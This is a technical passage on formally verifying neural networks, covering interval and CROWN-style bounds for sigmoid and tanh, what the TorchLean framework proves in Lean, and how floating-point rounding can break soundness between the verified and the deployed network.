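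For tanh on [−2, 1] with s = 0.582, the three values are 0.19997, 0.17959 and 0.19879. Rounding the largest up to three decimals gives 0.200, the intercept used earlier. The slope and tangent point no longer have to be exact. Only the three values need guaranteed upper limits, which interval arithmetic can provide if the library's functions have known error bounds.

### What TorchLean proves for sigmoid and tanh

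Another approach is to have a separate program check the argument. *TorchLean* (George, Cruden and colleagues, 2026) describes a framework for building, running and verifying neural networks in Lean, a programming language and proof assistant. Lean's kernel, a small core program, checks every step of a proof.

TorchLean's *Verification* guide distinguishes three levels of certainty. A statement is proved if Lean has a theorem for it, and checked if Lean has recomputed or validated a result from another program. Anything else that the conclusion depends on is an assumption.

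For sigmoid and tanh, the proved part is the simplest bound: if x is in [l, u], then f(x) is in [f(l), f(u)]. According to TorchLean's *Proof-level IBP certificate soundness for the graph dialect*, the tanh proof writes the function as sinh/cosh and shows that it is increasing because its derivative is positive. The sigmoid proof reuses a result from Lean's mathematics library. The proof of the main theorem then goes through the network one operation at a time. It shows that if the input is inside its interval and every operation's interval follows correctly from the previous ones, every value in the network is inside its interval.

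This theorem is about exact real numbers and constant bounds. In the two-neuron example, constant intervals give only y ≥ −2.69, while the best tangents give y ≥ −1.286. Intervals can also be too loose in larger networks. On 30 benchmark problems for MNIST networks, George and colleagues' interval method proved none, while their CROWN-style methods proved six. An external program that tunes its lines produced bounds for 13, but these count as TorchLean results only after Lean has replayed them.

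TorchLean also has a theorem for CROWN's sloped lines. It applies to any rule for drawing the lines, provided someone has separately proved that rule sound. The *Runtime CROWN operators* include sloped lines for ReLU, but only endpoint intervals for sigmoid and tanh. To use the theorem for chords and endpoint tangents, a developer would have to supply the case-by-case soundness proof for S-shaped functions.

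Other parts of TorchLean compute values without any guarantee. Its *Supplemental Activation Operators* include low-order approximations of sigmoid and tanh, with a warning that no theorem proves they are bounds. Such formulas are accurate only near zero. For example, the cubic approximation of tanh, x − x³/3, gives −0.67 at x = 2, where tanh is 0.96.

To connect the exact theorem to computer arithmetic, George and colleagues wrote a bit-by-bit model of 32-bit numbers in Lean. They proved that its core operations match exact arithmetic followed by rounding, as long as no value overflows or becomes NaN. For tanh and other functions outside that core, TorchLean can call Arb, a library that returns an interval around the true value. A rounding-safe bound on [−2, 1] would then take the lower end of Arb's interval for tanh(−2) and the upper end of its interval for tanh(1). This relies on the assumption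 that Arb is correct, which Lean doesn't prove.

Running everything in the bit-level model is slow. In a test on neural controllers, one stage took about 0.015 seconds in PyTorch and 1,212 seconds in TorchLean, roughly 80,000 times longer. Checking a finished result can be much faster. For a linear classifier of handwritten digits, the checker confirmed robustness for 318 of 360 images, taking an average of 0.03 milliseconds each.

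The benchmark runs used ordinary floating-point numbers for speed, and Lean's kernel can't check proofs about them without extra assumptions. Some TorchLean checkers accept an imported bound if it matches their own calculation within a tolerance. That tolerance has to be smaller than the margin by which the proof succeeds. Otherwise, the allowed error could be larger than the difference between an accepted bound and a rejected one. The newer project page, TorchLean's *Formalizing Neural Networks in Lean*, describes FloatLib, a component for choosing the numerical precision and proving bounds on rounding error.

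### The verified network and the deployed one

Even if a verifier makes no rounding errors, its proof may not hold for the deployed network, because the proof assumes exact real arithmetic and the deployed network rounds after every operation. For example, tanh is less than 1 on [10, 12] in exact arithmetic, but a 32-bit program can return exactly 1 there.

George and colleagues cite two papers from 2025 on this gap. Szász and colleagues argue that a verifier that is sound in theory isn't necessarily sound for a deployed floating-point network. Hwang and colleagues show that robust approximation results for such networks require an explicit description of the arithmetic.

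That description has to include the hardware and software. George and colleagues point out that graphics processors may add numbers in an order that varies between runs, and libraries may use different versions of the same operation. Lower precision widens the gap. In the common 16-bit half-precision format, neighboring numbers between 0.5 and 1 are about 0.0005 apart, which is 8,192 times the 32-bit spacing.

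Singh and colleagues claim that DeepZ and DeepPoly are sound under floating-point arithmetic, and list Reluplex and Fast-Lin as unsound. They made those judgements in 2018 and 2019, but in *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot still see a significant gap between verifiers' theoretical soundness and their implementation. PyTorch's standard operations round to the nearest floating-point number, so a verifier built on it, such as auto_LiRPA, needs its own error terms or margins to close that gap.

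### Do errors this small matter?

In practice, rounding errors rarely change an answer. If all 12,000 lines in a large network were wrong by 2 × 10⁻⁸ and each had a coefficient of 1 in the output, the total error would be 0.00024. Many proofs succeed by far more than this. In the two-neuron example, the proof with x₂ split at zero has a margin of 0.006, about 100,000 times the 32-bit spacing. Using 64-bit numbers makes the errors about 500 million times smaller.

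But common verification methods tend to stop at tiny margins, which can be smaller than the rounding error. CROWN's binary search for the certified radius ends where the lower bound is barely above zero. Branch and bound discards a case as soon as its bound becomes positive, and a single wrongly discarded case can invalidate the proof. Tuning may also stop at the first positive bound.

An attacker can also look for such cases deliberately. George and colleagues cite Jia and Rinard, who showed in 2020 that numerical error can be exploited to refute robustness claims. A small average error therefore gives little protection, because the attacker needs only one input where the error invalidates the claim.

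A verifier can allow for rounding errors by requiring the final bound to exceed a threshold τ instead of zero. The threshold must cover both the verifier's rounding error and the largest possible difference between the deployed network's score margin and the margin in exact arithmetic. In a binary search for the certified radius, this makes the radius slightly smaller. If the bound is above zero but does not exceed τ, the verifier can repeat the computation at higher precision or report the result as undecided.
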